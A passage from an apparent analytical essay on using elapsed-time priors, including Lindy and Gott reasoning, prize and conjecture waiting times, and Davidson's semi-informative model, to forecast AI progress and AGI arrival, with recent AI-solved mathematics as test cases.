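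The corpus comes with a smaller set of 110 problems that were open at the start of 2026 and have since been solved, with the month of each solution. Yao and colleagues found 34 solutions from the first half of the year and 76 from July to September. According to the solution materials, AI supplied the key mathematics in 55 cases and gave lesser assistance in 36. The materials for the other 19 contain no mention of AI. Solutions credited mainly to AI rose from 14 in the first half of the year to 41 in the following three months.

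These 110 problems cannot be used to estimate a hazard rate, because the researchers selected them for having been solved. The researchers combined them with 90 open problems to make a benchmark, so the solved share of 55% reflects its design. But the months in which the 110 problems were solved show how quickly the calendar effect grew.

Yao and colleagues also tested whether AI agents could find the solutions themselves. On a subset with 40 solved problems, agents without access to outside sources solved at most seven. With web access they solved up to 27, nearly always after finding the published solution. A researcher who saw only the final answers could easily mistake a published solution for a new one, as happened with the Erdős problems.

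The corpus may be more useful for future tests. Distinguishing constant hazard from v = 1 over 14 years would take a few thousand conjectures, and the corpus has 3,389 with dates, including any duplicates. If AI keeps the solving rate ten times higher than before, the number of solutions otherwise expected over those 14 years could arrive in less than two. A researcher would first have to confirm which problems were open in October 2026 and then track all of them, whether or not anyone announced a result.

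### Neglected problems

Even a complete list of ages would not show how much work had gone into each problem. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, say that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were "obscure, forgotten by human mathematicians until the website popularised them". The solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Such a problem might have received only a few weeks of work in the sixty years it was open.

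Suppose a problem has a hazard of 20% per researcher-year, but mathematicians have worked on it for only one month in sixty years. It had a 98% chance of staying open that long. Gott's rule gives it a 1.6% chance of being solved in the next year. If an AI system does a researcher-year of work on it in that year, the actual chance is 18%. Gott's rule gives too low a figure because it counts all sixty years as if mathematicians had been trying to solve the problem throughout.

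Neglect can also distort the natural experiment. If old problems are more likely to have been forgotten, AI may solve many of them because they are easy, and the hazard will seem to hold steady or even rise with age. This would look like evidence against Lindy reasoning, but it would be weak evidence about problems that people had worked on continuously.

Bloom's website drew attention to forgotten problems from 2023 onward, and human mathematicians might have solved some of them soon afterward even without AI. The jump in the solving rate therefore reflects both better tools and the website's list of problems, and these two effects cannot be separated using the dates alone.

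### Problems chosen because they were hard

To reduce the effect of neglect, Bloom selected 65 problems that seemed especially difficult and interesting from 652 open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom turned these into 68 conjectures for an AI benchmark. Most of them had received much attention over several decades. All 68 were open in August 2026, so this is another list fixed in advance.

Five AI models made one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and up to 72 hours. Success required a full proof or disproof in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. These scores may understate mathematical ability, because a model could have found a correct argument but failed to translate it into Lean.

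In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. One of the five was problem 1, which dates from 1931 and was probably the oldest of Erdős's open problems. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum. Erdős conjectured a limit on how tightly such a set could be packed, and Astra found a counterexample. If age made no difference, the oldest of the 68 conjectures would have had a 7% chance of being among the five solved, so this is slight evidence against Lindy reasoning.

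Another of the five was the Erdős–Sós conjecture from 1962, about which trees, or branching networks, must appear inside a network with enough links. Bloom describes Astra's full proof as "surprisingly short and elegant". Neglect cannot explain why this problem stayed open for 64 years, because mathematicians had already proved many special cases.

An AI model can also attempt the same problem many times from the same starting point. The history of mathematics offers no such repeated trials, because mathematicians normally solve a conjecture only once. The table shows Astra's record.

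| Problem | Attempts | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 | 6 |
| 126 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 548 (Erdős–Sós) | 3 | 1 |
| 571 | 3 | 1 |
| 56 other conjectures | 172 | 0 |

Astra succeeded in 14 of these 192 attempts, or 7%. If every conjecture had a 7% chance of being solved in each attempt, the probability of solving a given conjecture in all six attempts would be less than one in a million. The conjectures therefore differ greatly in difficulty, even though Bloom had tried to choose only hard problems. The budgets varied between attempts, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

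This is direct evidence of mixed difficulty, whereas other tests gave only indirect evidence from the shape of a survival curve. It also suggests that failed attempts are a better guide to difficulty than age. A conjecture that Astra has failed to solve three times is probably harder for it than problem 74, which dates from the early 1980s, regardless of the conjecture's age.

The hard Erdős problems were also solved more slowly than the rest at first. Bloom estimated that AI had solved three to five problems of this caliber by August 2026. Counting these together with the 68 still-open problems chosen in August, AI would have solved roughly 4% to 7% of the hard problems. By the end of August, the maintainers had marked as resolved about 21% of the other problems open at some point since September 2025, though this figure again includes old solutions.

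Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October. A constant hazard of 1/170 a year for each conjecture predicts 0.1 solutions in three months. The 17 solutions are not independent, however, because many came through OpenAI's October release, and one new idea could settle several related conjectures.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026, 92 years after Leray's work on the equations. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) presents an AI-generated proof that smooth fluid motion can break down in finite time, and a Lean version of the proof. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* explains that the claim covers both statements in the Clay Institute's formulation that assert such a breakdown, and the proof involves a smooth external force on the fluid.

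Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the Navier-Stokes problem as solved on the day of the announcement. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the Clay Institute had not accepted it. On 29 November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still described the solution as controversial. The institute's two-year waiting period rules out official acceptance before autumn 2028.

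Part of the controversy is about credit. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this. The dispute affects how much of the solution to attribute to AI, but not whether the proof is correct or how long the problem was open.

The effort behind the claim shows how poorly elapsed time measures the work done on a problem. According to International Business Times, about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, equivalent to one agent working without a break for 100 years. An agent-year is not the same as a researcher-year, so this does not measure how much human work the agents replaced. But the total effort spent on the problem jumped in those four days, while the problem's age hardly changed.

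OpenAI also chose the problem partly because of news of others' progress. It said its effort began after it heard rumors that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a related problem. When one group's progress leads another to work on a problem, solutions tend to arrive in clusters, and a test that treats them as independent will overstate the strength of its evidence.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released a much larger set of results, 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, from an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The independent mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release had not endorsed the results.

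Few errors came to light at first, relative to the size of the release. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, citing Retraction Watch, reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. In late November, Infobae still reported three withdrawals and said that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof.

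More than half of the main results therefore depend on proofs that no computer has checked. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious. Human checking may be slow because some of the manuscripts are hard to follow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recounts that a senior colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favorite problems. For now, the 722 manuscripts are best treated as claims, except where a Lean proof matches the original question.

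The success rate was about 9% if 372 of the 4,000 problems were solved, but the groups do not correspond exactly to problems, and some manuscripts give only partial solutions. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had generated some of the questions, because those questions were very specific or ran against expert opinion. Such questions would have no meaningful waiting time, like the problems from 2026 in Jin and colleagues' survey.

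The full list of problems could provide a better test of Lindy reasoning than any catalogue so far. Suppose half of the 4,000 problems were about 20 years old, half were about 80, and the model solved 372. If age made no difference, we would expect 186 solutions in each half. If each problem's chance of solution were proportional to its hazard on the v = 1 curve with a median of 117 years, we would expect about 219 among the younger problems and 153 among the older ones. The difference of 66 is more than three times the variation expected from chance.

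Such a test would need the date each problem was posed and some measure of the earlier work on it, including for the problems the model failed to solve. Sutherland has called on OpenAI to publish the failures, which number in the thousands, but OpenAI has not done so.

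## Histories of engineering goals and technology prizes

Davidson uses four reference classes for AGI and considers mathematical conjectures the least informative, because he doubts that solving one is much like developing AGI. The class he finds most relevant is ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to develop. He gives 11 examples, with a median completion time of 75 years.

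### Eleven successes

Davidson gives the dates in his supplement, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*. He describes ten cases, one of which, research on DNA, has two end points. Counting the two end points separately, and ending the nuclear case with the atomic bomb, reproduces his median of 75 years and mean of 78.

| Start | Finish | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1930: strong nuclear force unknown | 1945: atomic bomb | 15 |
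| 1927: components of DNA unidentified | 1957: roles of DNA, RNA and proteins understood | 30 |
| 1900: treatments for infection mostly folklore | 1962: most of today's antibiotic classes on the market | 62 |
| 1900: no controlled airplane flight | 1969: Moon landing and jumbo jet | 69 |
| 1945: first general-purpose digital computer | 2015: more than 3 billion internet users | 70 |
| 1895: electrons unknown | 1970: standard model of particle physics | 75 |
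| 1880: electrification begins in the US and Britain | 1960: electrification complete | 80 |
| 1789: first modern list of chemical elements | 1871: Mendeleev's periodic table | 82 |
| 1927: components of DNA unidentified | 2020: fast sequencing, synthesis and editing of DNA | 93 |
| 1881: first solar panel | 2017: 2.6% of the world's electricity from solar panels | 136 |
| 1712: first commercial steam engine | 1860: 80% of US power from steam | 148 |

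Many of these were not yet goals at the start. Physicists in 1895 could not have set out to complete the standard model, because they did not yet know that electrons existed. Physicists knew of no way to build an atomic bomb until the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938. Counted from that discovery, the bomb took seven years instead of 15.

The entries for computers, solar panels and steam engines have a different problem, because each counts from a date when somebody already had a working machine. The 148 years for steam measure how long Americans took to adopt the engine rather than the time needed to invent it.

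The list also has surprisingly few short waits. A constant hazard with a mean of 78 years predicts that about six of the 11 would finish within 60 years, and only two did. This more likely reflects how Davidson chose the end points than a hazard that rises with age. He wanted to show how much a field can achieve in several decades, so most entries end with a large transformation rather than the first success.

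### Adding goals that nobody has reached

Davidson acknowledges that he chose these examples because they turned out to be successes. The same bias affects Arbesman and Courtland's 18 solved problems. We can roughly estimate its size by adding unfinished goals as censored cases.

Four possible additions are fusion power (dated from 1951), AGI (1956), an HIV vaccine (1984) and cars that can drive themselves anywhere a person can (1986). The goals are 40 to 75 years old by these start dates, which are judgment calls. The table shows the results with these four added, and then with larger, invented groups of failures.

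| Cases | Median (Kaplan-Meier) | Mean, if the hazard is constant |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 successes | 75 years | 78 years |
| With the 4 open goals | 80 years | 99 years |
| With 11 open goals, each 70 years old | 82 years | 148 years |
| With 11 open goals, each 150 years old | 148 years | 228 years |

The median hardly changes when the open goals are young, because they leave the calculation at about the age where most successes occur, and nearly all the goals remaining after that are successes. The mean under constant hazard changes much more, because every year a goal stayed open lowers the estimated solving rate. It nearly doubles when there is one 70-year-old open goal for each success. If lasting failures outnumbered successes, there would be no median, since fewer than half of the goals would ever have been reached.

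Nobody has a complete list of what engineers have tried to build, so we don't know how many failures to add. Davidson uses his judgment and cuts his conservative estimate of the first-trial probability to a third of its original value. Under constant hazard, that is roughly equivalent to adding 25 open goals, each 70 years old.

Reviewers of his model suggested a much less encouraging reference class of "crazy-hard ancient ambitions", such as immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the Moon. Only the Moon flight has happened. If all six ambitions are about 2,000 years old, one success in a combined 12,000 years gives a hazard of 0.008% a year, about 150 times lower than the 1.3% from Davidson's successes. But hardly anyone could work seriously on a flight to the Moon before the twentieth century, so most of those years involved no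 real attempt.

Abandoned projects are another difficulty. The United States worked on a nuclear-powered bomber from 1946 until President Kennedy canceled the program in 1961. We could enter the bomber as a case censored at 15 years. But governments tend to cancel projects that look hopeless, so treating canceled projects as ordinary censored cases makes the hazard at higher ages look too high. Davidson makes a related argument in defense of his list, that a field would probably not keep working on AGI for decades if it were a non-starter, so the long effort is some evidence that AGI belongs with the successes.

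### When did powered flight start and finish?

A conjecture has a written statement and is settled by a proof or counterexample, but engineering goals usually have no fixed statement or agreed end. People wanted to fly for thousands of years before anyone had a workable design, and they kept improving airplanes long after the first one flew.

We could reasonably date the start of serious work on powered flight to 1799, when George Cayley drew an aircraft with fixed wings, a tail and a separate means of propulsion, or to 1891, when Otto Lilienthal began a long series of glider flights. We could date the finish to 1903, when the Wright brothers made their first powered flight, or to Davidson's date of 1969, when a jumbo jet that could carry 366 passengers flew.

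| | Finish in 1903 | Finish in 1969 |
|---|---|---|
| Start in 1799 | 104 years | 170 years |
| Start in 1891 | 12 years | 78 years |

The longest of these waits is 14 times the shortest. If we replaced Davidson's 69 years with each of them in turn, the mean of his list would range from 73 to 87 years and the median from 75 to 80. But flight is only one of the 11 entries, and most of the others could be redated just as easily.

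The choice of dates affects an elapsed-time prior's forecasts as well as the average, because the forecasts depend on the goal's age. In 1902, the goal of powered flight was either 11 or 103 years old, depending on the start date. Gott's rule would have given it an 8% chance of success within the next year at the younger age and a 1% chance at the older.

Researchers who score technology forecasts face the same ambiguity about finish dates. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, note that by a new technology a forecaster could mean a component, a complete usable system, or the capability that the system provides. They chose the system, and counted it as available once engineers had built one and qualified it through tests, or once somebody had sold it or used it, even experimentally. They did not require success in actual missions,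 because that depends on whether there is a war. Other forecasters, whose work they review, instead predicted when a technology would reach 30% adoption in industrialized countries. Powered flight would have met Kott and Perconti's standard within a few years of 1903, but would have taken decades longer to reach 30% adoption.

### Prizes

Prizes remove much of this ambiguity because the sponsor announces a goal on a known date and usually sets a test for success. For AI Impacts, Santos and Korzekwa compiled a table of such inducement prizes with their years and outcomes. The table below combines four of their entries with a second Kremer prize and two prizes from the X Prize Foundation.

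| Prize and goal | Offered | Won | Outcome | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longitude Prize: find a ship's longitude at sea | 1714 | 1735, 1762 or 1773 | John Harrison, paid in stages | 21 to 59 years |
| Orteig Prize: fly nonstop between New York and Paris | 1919 | 1927 | Charles Lindbergh | 8 years |
| Kremer Prize: fly a figure of eight by human power | 1959 | 1977 | Paul MacCready's team | 18 years |
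| Kremer Prize: cross the English Channel by human power | 1977 | 1979 | Paul MacCready's team | 2 years |
| Ansari X Prize: private crewed spaceflight | 1996 | 2004 | Burt Rutan's team | 8 years |
| DARPA Grand Challenge: driverless race across a desert | 2004 | 2005 | Stanford University's team | 1 year |
| Google Lunar X Prize: private rover on the Moon | 2007 | Never | Expired in 2018 | More than 10 years |

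It is unclear when Harrison won the Longitude Prize, even though the prize had a written test. Santos and Korzekwa give 1735, when he completed his first sea clock. His fourth timekeeper, a much better design, passed its trial on a voyage to Jamaica that ended in early 1762. The officials in charge doubted the result and demanded more tests, and Parliament made its last large payment to him in 1773.

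With 1762 as the date for Longitude, the seven prizes were open for about 96 years in total, and people won six of them. This gives a hazard of 6.3% a year and a half-life of 11 years. The other possible dates for Longitude give rates from 5.6% to 8.8%. All these rates are at least about ten times the rate for famous conjectures, but that doesn't mean engineering goals in general are that much easier.

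One reason is that sponsors offer prizes for goals they think are close. A Channel crossing was an obvious next step once MacCready's aircraft had flown a figure of eight, and his team made it within two years. In the earlier example of a proof with three equally slow steps, the mean wait was 100 years. If a sponsor offered a prize only after mathematicians had finished two of the steps, the mean wait would be 33 years. A table of dates does not show the progress that the sponsor knew about when offering the prize.

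Most of a goal's history can therefore come before the prize offer. Philip III of Spain offered a reward for finding longitude at sea in 1598, more than a century before the British prize, and nobody won it. Harrison's Jamaica trial came 164 years after Philip's offer, but only 48 years after the British one. Leonardo da Vinci sketched wings powered by human muscles in the 1480s. If we date the goal of human-powered flight from then, it was over 470 years old when Henry Kremer offered his first prize, and Gott's rule would have given it about a 4% chance of success within 18 years.

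Deadlines also shorten the recorded waits, because no prize can be won after it lapses. Suppose sponsors offer many prizes with ten-year deadlines, for goals with a constant hazard of 5% a year. The true mean wait is 20 years, but only 39% of the prizes are won before the deadline, and those take 4.6 years on average. An analyst who looked only at the winners would underestimate the mean wait by a factor of more than four. Recording the goal of each lapsed prize as still unmet at ten years would remove this error.

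The organizers of the Google Lunar X Prize extended its original 2012 deadline several times before giving up in March 2018. In 2024 Intuitive Machines landed the first private spacecraft on the Moon, though it tipped over and did not attempt the 500-meter journey that the prize required. Sponsors can also restart a lapsed prize. Raymond Orteig's original offer ran for five years without attracting a serious attempt, and he renewed it in 1925. A researcher who measured from the renewal would record a wait of two years instead of eight.

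Many prizes provide no data on how long a goal takes to reach. *A Guide to Challenge Prizes 2026* distinguishes prizes for the first team to reach a target, such as the Ansari X Prize, from the more common prizes for the best entry at a final deadline. In a best-entry contest, the organizers set the award date in advance, so it does not indicate how hard the goal was.

A prize may also speed up the work it is supposed to measure. Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022), in *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?*, found little empirical evidence about how prizes affect innovation overall, but concluded that prizes can attract private money and steer research. If so, the hazard after a prize is offered is higher than it would have been without the prize, by an unknown amount.

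The seven prizes do not strongly favor either view of age. If Longitude is dated to 1762, the record is 1.5 times as probable under the best constant hazard as under the best curve with v = 1. Using 1735 raises this ratio to 3, and using 1773 lowers it to 1.1. This disputed date therefore matters more than the difference between the two theories, and all three ratios are well below the 20-to-1 standard used earlier.

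Prizes could become more useful as evidence because the waits until they are won are short. If prizes have a half-life of 11 years, following about 120 of them for some 19 years each would be enough to distinguish constant hazard from v = 1. However, sponsors would have to leave the prizes open for that long, and the researcher would have to include every prize offered, not just the famous ones. The test would also measure age only from the date of the offer, and the goal itself may be much older.

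### Scoring dated forecasts

Past forecasts are another source of evidence. If someone wrote in 1990 that a technology would arrive in 2000, we can check whether it did. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested whether nine attributes of a forecast, including its method, affected its accuracy.

Carie Mullins, one of the four authors, had worked on the underlying project for the US Department of Defense. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) gives the numbers from her 2012 report. Analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 specific enough to assess, and could verify 1,055. An earlier stage of the project had covered 310 forecasts.

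In the 2013 paper, only two of the nine attributes had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones, and shorter-horizon forecasts did better than longer ones. Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecast dates were as likely to be too early as too late.

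Kott and Perconti report that forecasts of up to ten years succeeded 38% to 39% of the time, and forecasts of 11 years or more 14% of the time. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year. For example, a ten-year forecast made in 1990 would have succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

This rule allows a useful comparison with elapsed-time priors. Suppose a technology arrives at a constant hazard λ and the forecaster knows λ exactly. With a horizon of h years, the chance of success is

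exp(−0.7λh) − exp(−1.3λh),

which is never more than 22%, however carefully the forecaster chooses h. Memoryless waits vary too much for anyone to do better. On the v = 1 curve, the waits are even more spread out, and the limit is 15% at any age.

The 38% success rate for short horizons is well above both limits, so the forecasters must have known more than a typical waiting time, presumably because they could see prototypes or extend a steady trend. Part of the gap may come from selection, since analysts could verify only about half of the usable forecasts, and an event that happened is probably easier to verify than one that did not. But the result suggests that somebody with detailed knowledge of a technology can forecast a few years ahead much better than any rule based on age.

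Beyond ten years this advantage seems to disappear. The success rate is 14%, whereas a forecaster who knew only the correct median wait would achieve 21% under constant hazard and 15% under v = 1. The closer match to 15% is not evidence for Lindy reasoning, because a wrong estimate of the median would lower the success rate under either theory.

### Why a later study found 76%

Kott and Perconti's own results look far better. They asked ten senior US Army scientists to judge 81 forecasts about military technology in 2020, taken from five publications of the 1990s. Each forecast received four to ten assessments, on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average score was 0.76, over horizons of 20 years or more.

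Differences in scoring probably explain most of the contrast with Fye and colleagues. Kott and Perconti asked whether a technology would exist by 2020, so one that arrived in 2001 counted as a full success. Under the 30% rule, a 25-year forecast made in 1995 would have failed if the technology had arrived in 2001. Kott and Perconti also gave partial credit and dropped statements too vague to assess, along with any conditions the original forecasters had attached. They did not look for new technologies that nobody had predicted.

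In their results, forecasts about sensing, communication and computing had an average accuracy of 0.87, while forecasts about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Fye and colleagues likewise found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others. These differences matter for a prior based on elapsed time because they show that engineering goals vary in difficulty, even within one army's plans.

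If we treat the 0.76 as the share of technologies completed in about 25 years, the hazard is close to 6% a year. This figure is rough because a few of the forecasts predicted that something would not be available. It is similar to the rate for prizes, probably for the same reason. The forecasters chose technologies they already expected to see within three decades.

### Horizon is not age

Both studies recorded each forecast's horizon, the time from the forecast to the predicted date. Neither measured how the remaining wait depends on the goal's age, the time since people first pursued it. A 1955 forecast that fusion power was 20 years away has the same horizon as a 2015 forecast that it was 20 years away, but the goal was 60 years older in 2015. The finding that long-range forecasts fail more often is therefore not evidence that old goals take longer.

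The closest attribute that Fye and colleagues tested was the maturity of the technology, which had no significant effect on forecast accuracy. That test could not have answered the question, because forecasters could be equally accurate about mature and immature technologies even if one kind took three times as long as the other, as long as they allowed for the difference.

These studies also have more general weaknesses. In 2019, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the funder that published Davidson's model, looked for systematic evaluations of long-range forecasts. It found only a few, including these two, and judged that they all shared many of the same limitations. For instance, forecasters seldom stated how confident they were, which makes it hard to tell a bad forecast from an unlucky one.

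None of these works estimates a hazard rate by age for engineering goals. Davidson's list contains only successes, the prizes are few and most restart the count of elapsed time, and the forecasting studies omit the age of each goal. Their data are compatible with constant hazard, Lindy reasoning, and a hazard that rises as a goal gets closer. If the median wait is 75 years, distinguishing constant hazard from v = 1 would require following about 120 goals set at the same time, including the failures, for nearly 130 years.

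### One hundred innovations from 1967

One existing list comes close to that size. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published one hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) had a panel of technologists and futurists judge the results in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* The panel rated fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, and more than 55% to 60% of the innovations did not occur in the twentieth century. Kott and Perconti report that about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field.

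Kahn and Wiener wrote their list of innovations in advance, so it includes those that did not occur in time. If 40% to 45% occurred within 33 years and the hazard was constant, it was 1.5% to 1.8% a year. This is about three times the rate for famous conjectures and a quarter of the rate for prizes. It may still be too high for engineering goals in general, since Kahn and Wiener included only innovations they considered very likely.

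Another panel could now judge the same list at age 59. If 57 or 58 innovations were still missing in 2000, a constant hazard predicts that about 20 of them would have appeared by 2026. The v = 1 curve through the same point predicts about 14. Chance would typically move either number by three or four, so the result would favor one theory only slightly. A more informative test would be to find out when people first pursued each of the hundred innovations and check whether those that were already old in 1967 arrived more slowly than the new ones.

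## Models that turn these waiting times into a forecast of AGI

Davidson's model, published in March 2021, is the main attempt to turn records like these into a forecast of AGI. It uses data up to the end of 2020 to estimate the chance of AGI by the end of 2036. By his definition, AGI must also cost no more than a human would for the same work.

Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956. Each year this person hears how many people worked on AI, how much computing power they used, and that nobody has built AGI yet. The person also knows how long other ambitious projects took, but nothing about what AI systems can do. The model estimates what this person should believe about when AGI might arrive. Davidson offers the result as a starting point for forecasters to adjust using evidence about AI itself.

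### Laplace's rule applied to AGI

The simplest version counts calendar years from 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. By the end of 2020, 64 years had passed without AGI. Laplace's rule then gives a 1/66 chance of success in 2021, and the chance of 16 more failures is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 = 80%.

This leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson rejects this figure because the same rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast, as a forecaster in 1956 would have known. A forecaster who started with those odds would still be too optimistic after 64 years without AGI.

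With shorter trials, Laplace's rule gives an even higher probability of AGI in the first years, but its forecast for 2036 stays at 20%. As the trials get shorter, the rule approaches Gott's, which gives 16/(64 + 16), or exactly 20%.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, defended Laplace's rule in a comment on the forum post that introduced Davidson's model, *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021). He pointed out that the Dartmouth organizers were very optimistic, expecting a significant advance from ten people in one summer. He also suspected Davidson of counting the same evidence twice. If we call AGI "highly ambitious" because 65 years of work have failed to produce it, we shouldn't lower the forecast once for the ambition and again for the failures.

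Davidson replied that AGI would have looked highly ambitious in 1956 too, because it would automate nearly all labor. Even his best examples of fast progress took more than 50 years on average. But he conceded that knowing about the failures might have influenced the starting probability he chose, which would make his forecast too low.

He also gave an example that counts heavily against Laplace's rule. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 put 20% on AGI being impossible and 80% on Laplace's rule. By 2020, the failures would have raised the probability that AGI is impossible to more than 90%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would be less than 2%. If the forecaster had started with a 1/100 chance in the first year instead of Laplace's 1/2, the probability that AGI is impossible would have risen only to 29%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 6.3%. The lower starting chance gives the higher forecast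 because 64 years of failure are much weaker evidence against it.

### The start date and the number of virtual successes

Davidson's model has four inputs: the first-trial probability 1/N, the number of virtual successes v, the start date, and the definition of a trial. As before, after n failures, the next trial succeeds with probability 1/(N + n/v).

Davidson mostly counts from 1956 but also tries much earlier and later dates. With N = 100 and v = 1, starting in 1956 gives an 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036. Starting in 2000, about when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to a human brain's, raises this to 12%.

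One could also start counting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work. This gives a 0.22% chance of AGI by 2036, but it treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year of modern research. When Davidson weights each year by technological progress, measured by the growth of French income per person, the seven thousand years before 1956 amount to only 139 trials, and the chance by 2036 rises to 5.0%.

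When v is 1, the failures add to N, so an earlier start date has the same effect as a lower first-trial probability. Someone who starts in 5000 BC with a first-trial probability of 1/100 and counts 139 failures by 1956 has the same beliefs in that year as someone who starts then with 1/239.

Davidson favors values of v from 0.5 to 1 and generally uses 1. He chose this range by asking how much a century of failure should change a forecaster's mind. If the annual chance starts at 1/100, a century of failure lowers it to 1/1,100 when v is 0.1, to 1/200 when v is 1, and to 1/110 when v is 10. He finds the drop to 1/1,100 too large and the drop to 1/110 too small. He rules out constant hazard by arguing that nobody should still give AGI its original annual chance after 10,000 years of failed effort.

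These are intuitions about how uncertain a forecaster should be, and Davidson does not estimate v from waiting times. Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, two of the model's academic reviewers, suggested that v should be high if AGI clearly belongs to a class of projects that are all about equally hard, and low if it might belong to several quite different classes. This fits the earlier result that v is higher when the hazard rates in a list vary less.

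### Four reference classes for the first-trial probability

The first-trial probability affects the forecast most. When v is 1, a first-trial probability of 1/N implies an even chance of success within about N years. The table shows the limits and estimates that Davidson derives from his four reference classes, ordered by how informative he considers them.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Reasoning | Davidson's rating |
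|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to develop | Above 1/3,000; conservative estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | Such fields have often succeeded, so the chance of AGI within 100 years of effort should be more than 3% | Most informative |
| Technology that transforms work and society | Below 1/130 | Such changes are rare, with perhaps two so far, and AGI is less likely in a given year than a transformative change of any kind | Somewhat informative |
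| High-impact technology that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | With about ten such technologies, a higher figure would predict too many breakthroughs per decade | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | AI Impacts' survival curve | Least informative |

The ranking is nearly the reverse of one based on data quality, because Davidson considers the data on conjectures better than those for any other class. The class he trusts most, which contains the 11 successful technologies, allows values from 1/3,000 to 1/50. With v = 1 and a start in 1956, these give a 0.5% to 12% probability of AGI by 2036.

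Davidson combines the four classes by judgment and settles on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100. His central estimate of 1/300 gives a 25% chance of AGI in the first century of research and an even chance by about 2255. He considers all the arguments behind these figures fairly weak and thinks someone could reasonably differ from him by a factor of three or more in either direction.

When each trial is a calendar year, his central estimate gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated explanation of the model, mistakenly gives 4% as the first-trial probability, which would make the chance of AGI by 2036 about 15%.

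### Counting researchers and computing power

Calendar years ignore the rapid growth of AI research. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years that people have ever spent on AI. He bases this on a standard economic model in which the level of technology, A, grows as

dA/dt = δ·L·A^φ,

where L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ describes how earlier progress affects later research. If φ is less than 1, A is proportional to R^(1/(1−φ)), where R is the total of all researcher-years so far. Each 1% increase in R then raises A by the same percentage. Davidson assumes that each 1% increase in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

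Under this definition, a field that grows at a steady percentage rate completes the same number of trials every year. The effort clock described earlier counts the researcher-years themselves, so it speeds up as the field grows.

To set the chance per trial, Davidson assumes that the calendar-year forecast is right for a field that grows by 4.3% a year, the average for US research from 1930 to 2014. He estimates that AI research has grown by about 11% a year. Each year of AI research therefore counts as ln(1.11)/ln(1.043), or about 2.5, ordinary years. The 64 years of failure become 159, and the 16 years to 2036 become 40. With N = 300 and v = 1, the chance of AGI by 2036 is

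40/(300 + 159 + 40) = 8%.

Faster growth would raise this figure, but only up to a limit, because it also increases the number of past failures. If growth has been steady since 1956 and v is 1, the chance by 2036 cannot exceed 16/80, or 20%, the figure from Laplace's rule.

Counting each researcher-year as one trial would give a very different result. In a fast-growing field, the next few years add a large share of all the work done by then, so Laplace's rule would give a 71% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson rejects this definition because it puts most of the probability in about 20 years. Under the definition, a forecaster would also be just as confident after a thousand years of failure as before that AGI would arrive in the next year, if effort kept growing exponentially.

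A commenter on Davidson's forum post made a similar argument from Gott's rule. If the number of people interested in AI timing grows exponentially until AGI arrives, half of them will live within one doubling time of its arrival. With 11% annual growth, a random member of this group would have an even chance of seeing AGI within seven years. But Caves showed that Gott's rule needs a prior, and this argument likewise needs one for how many people will ever take an interest in AI timing.

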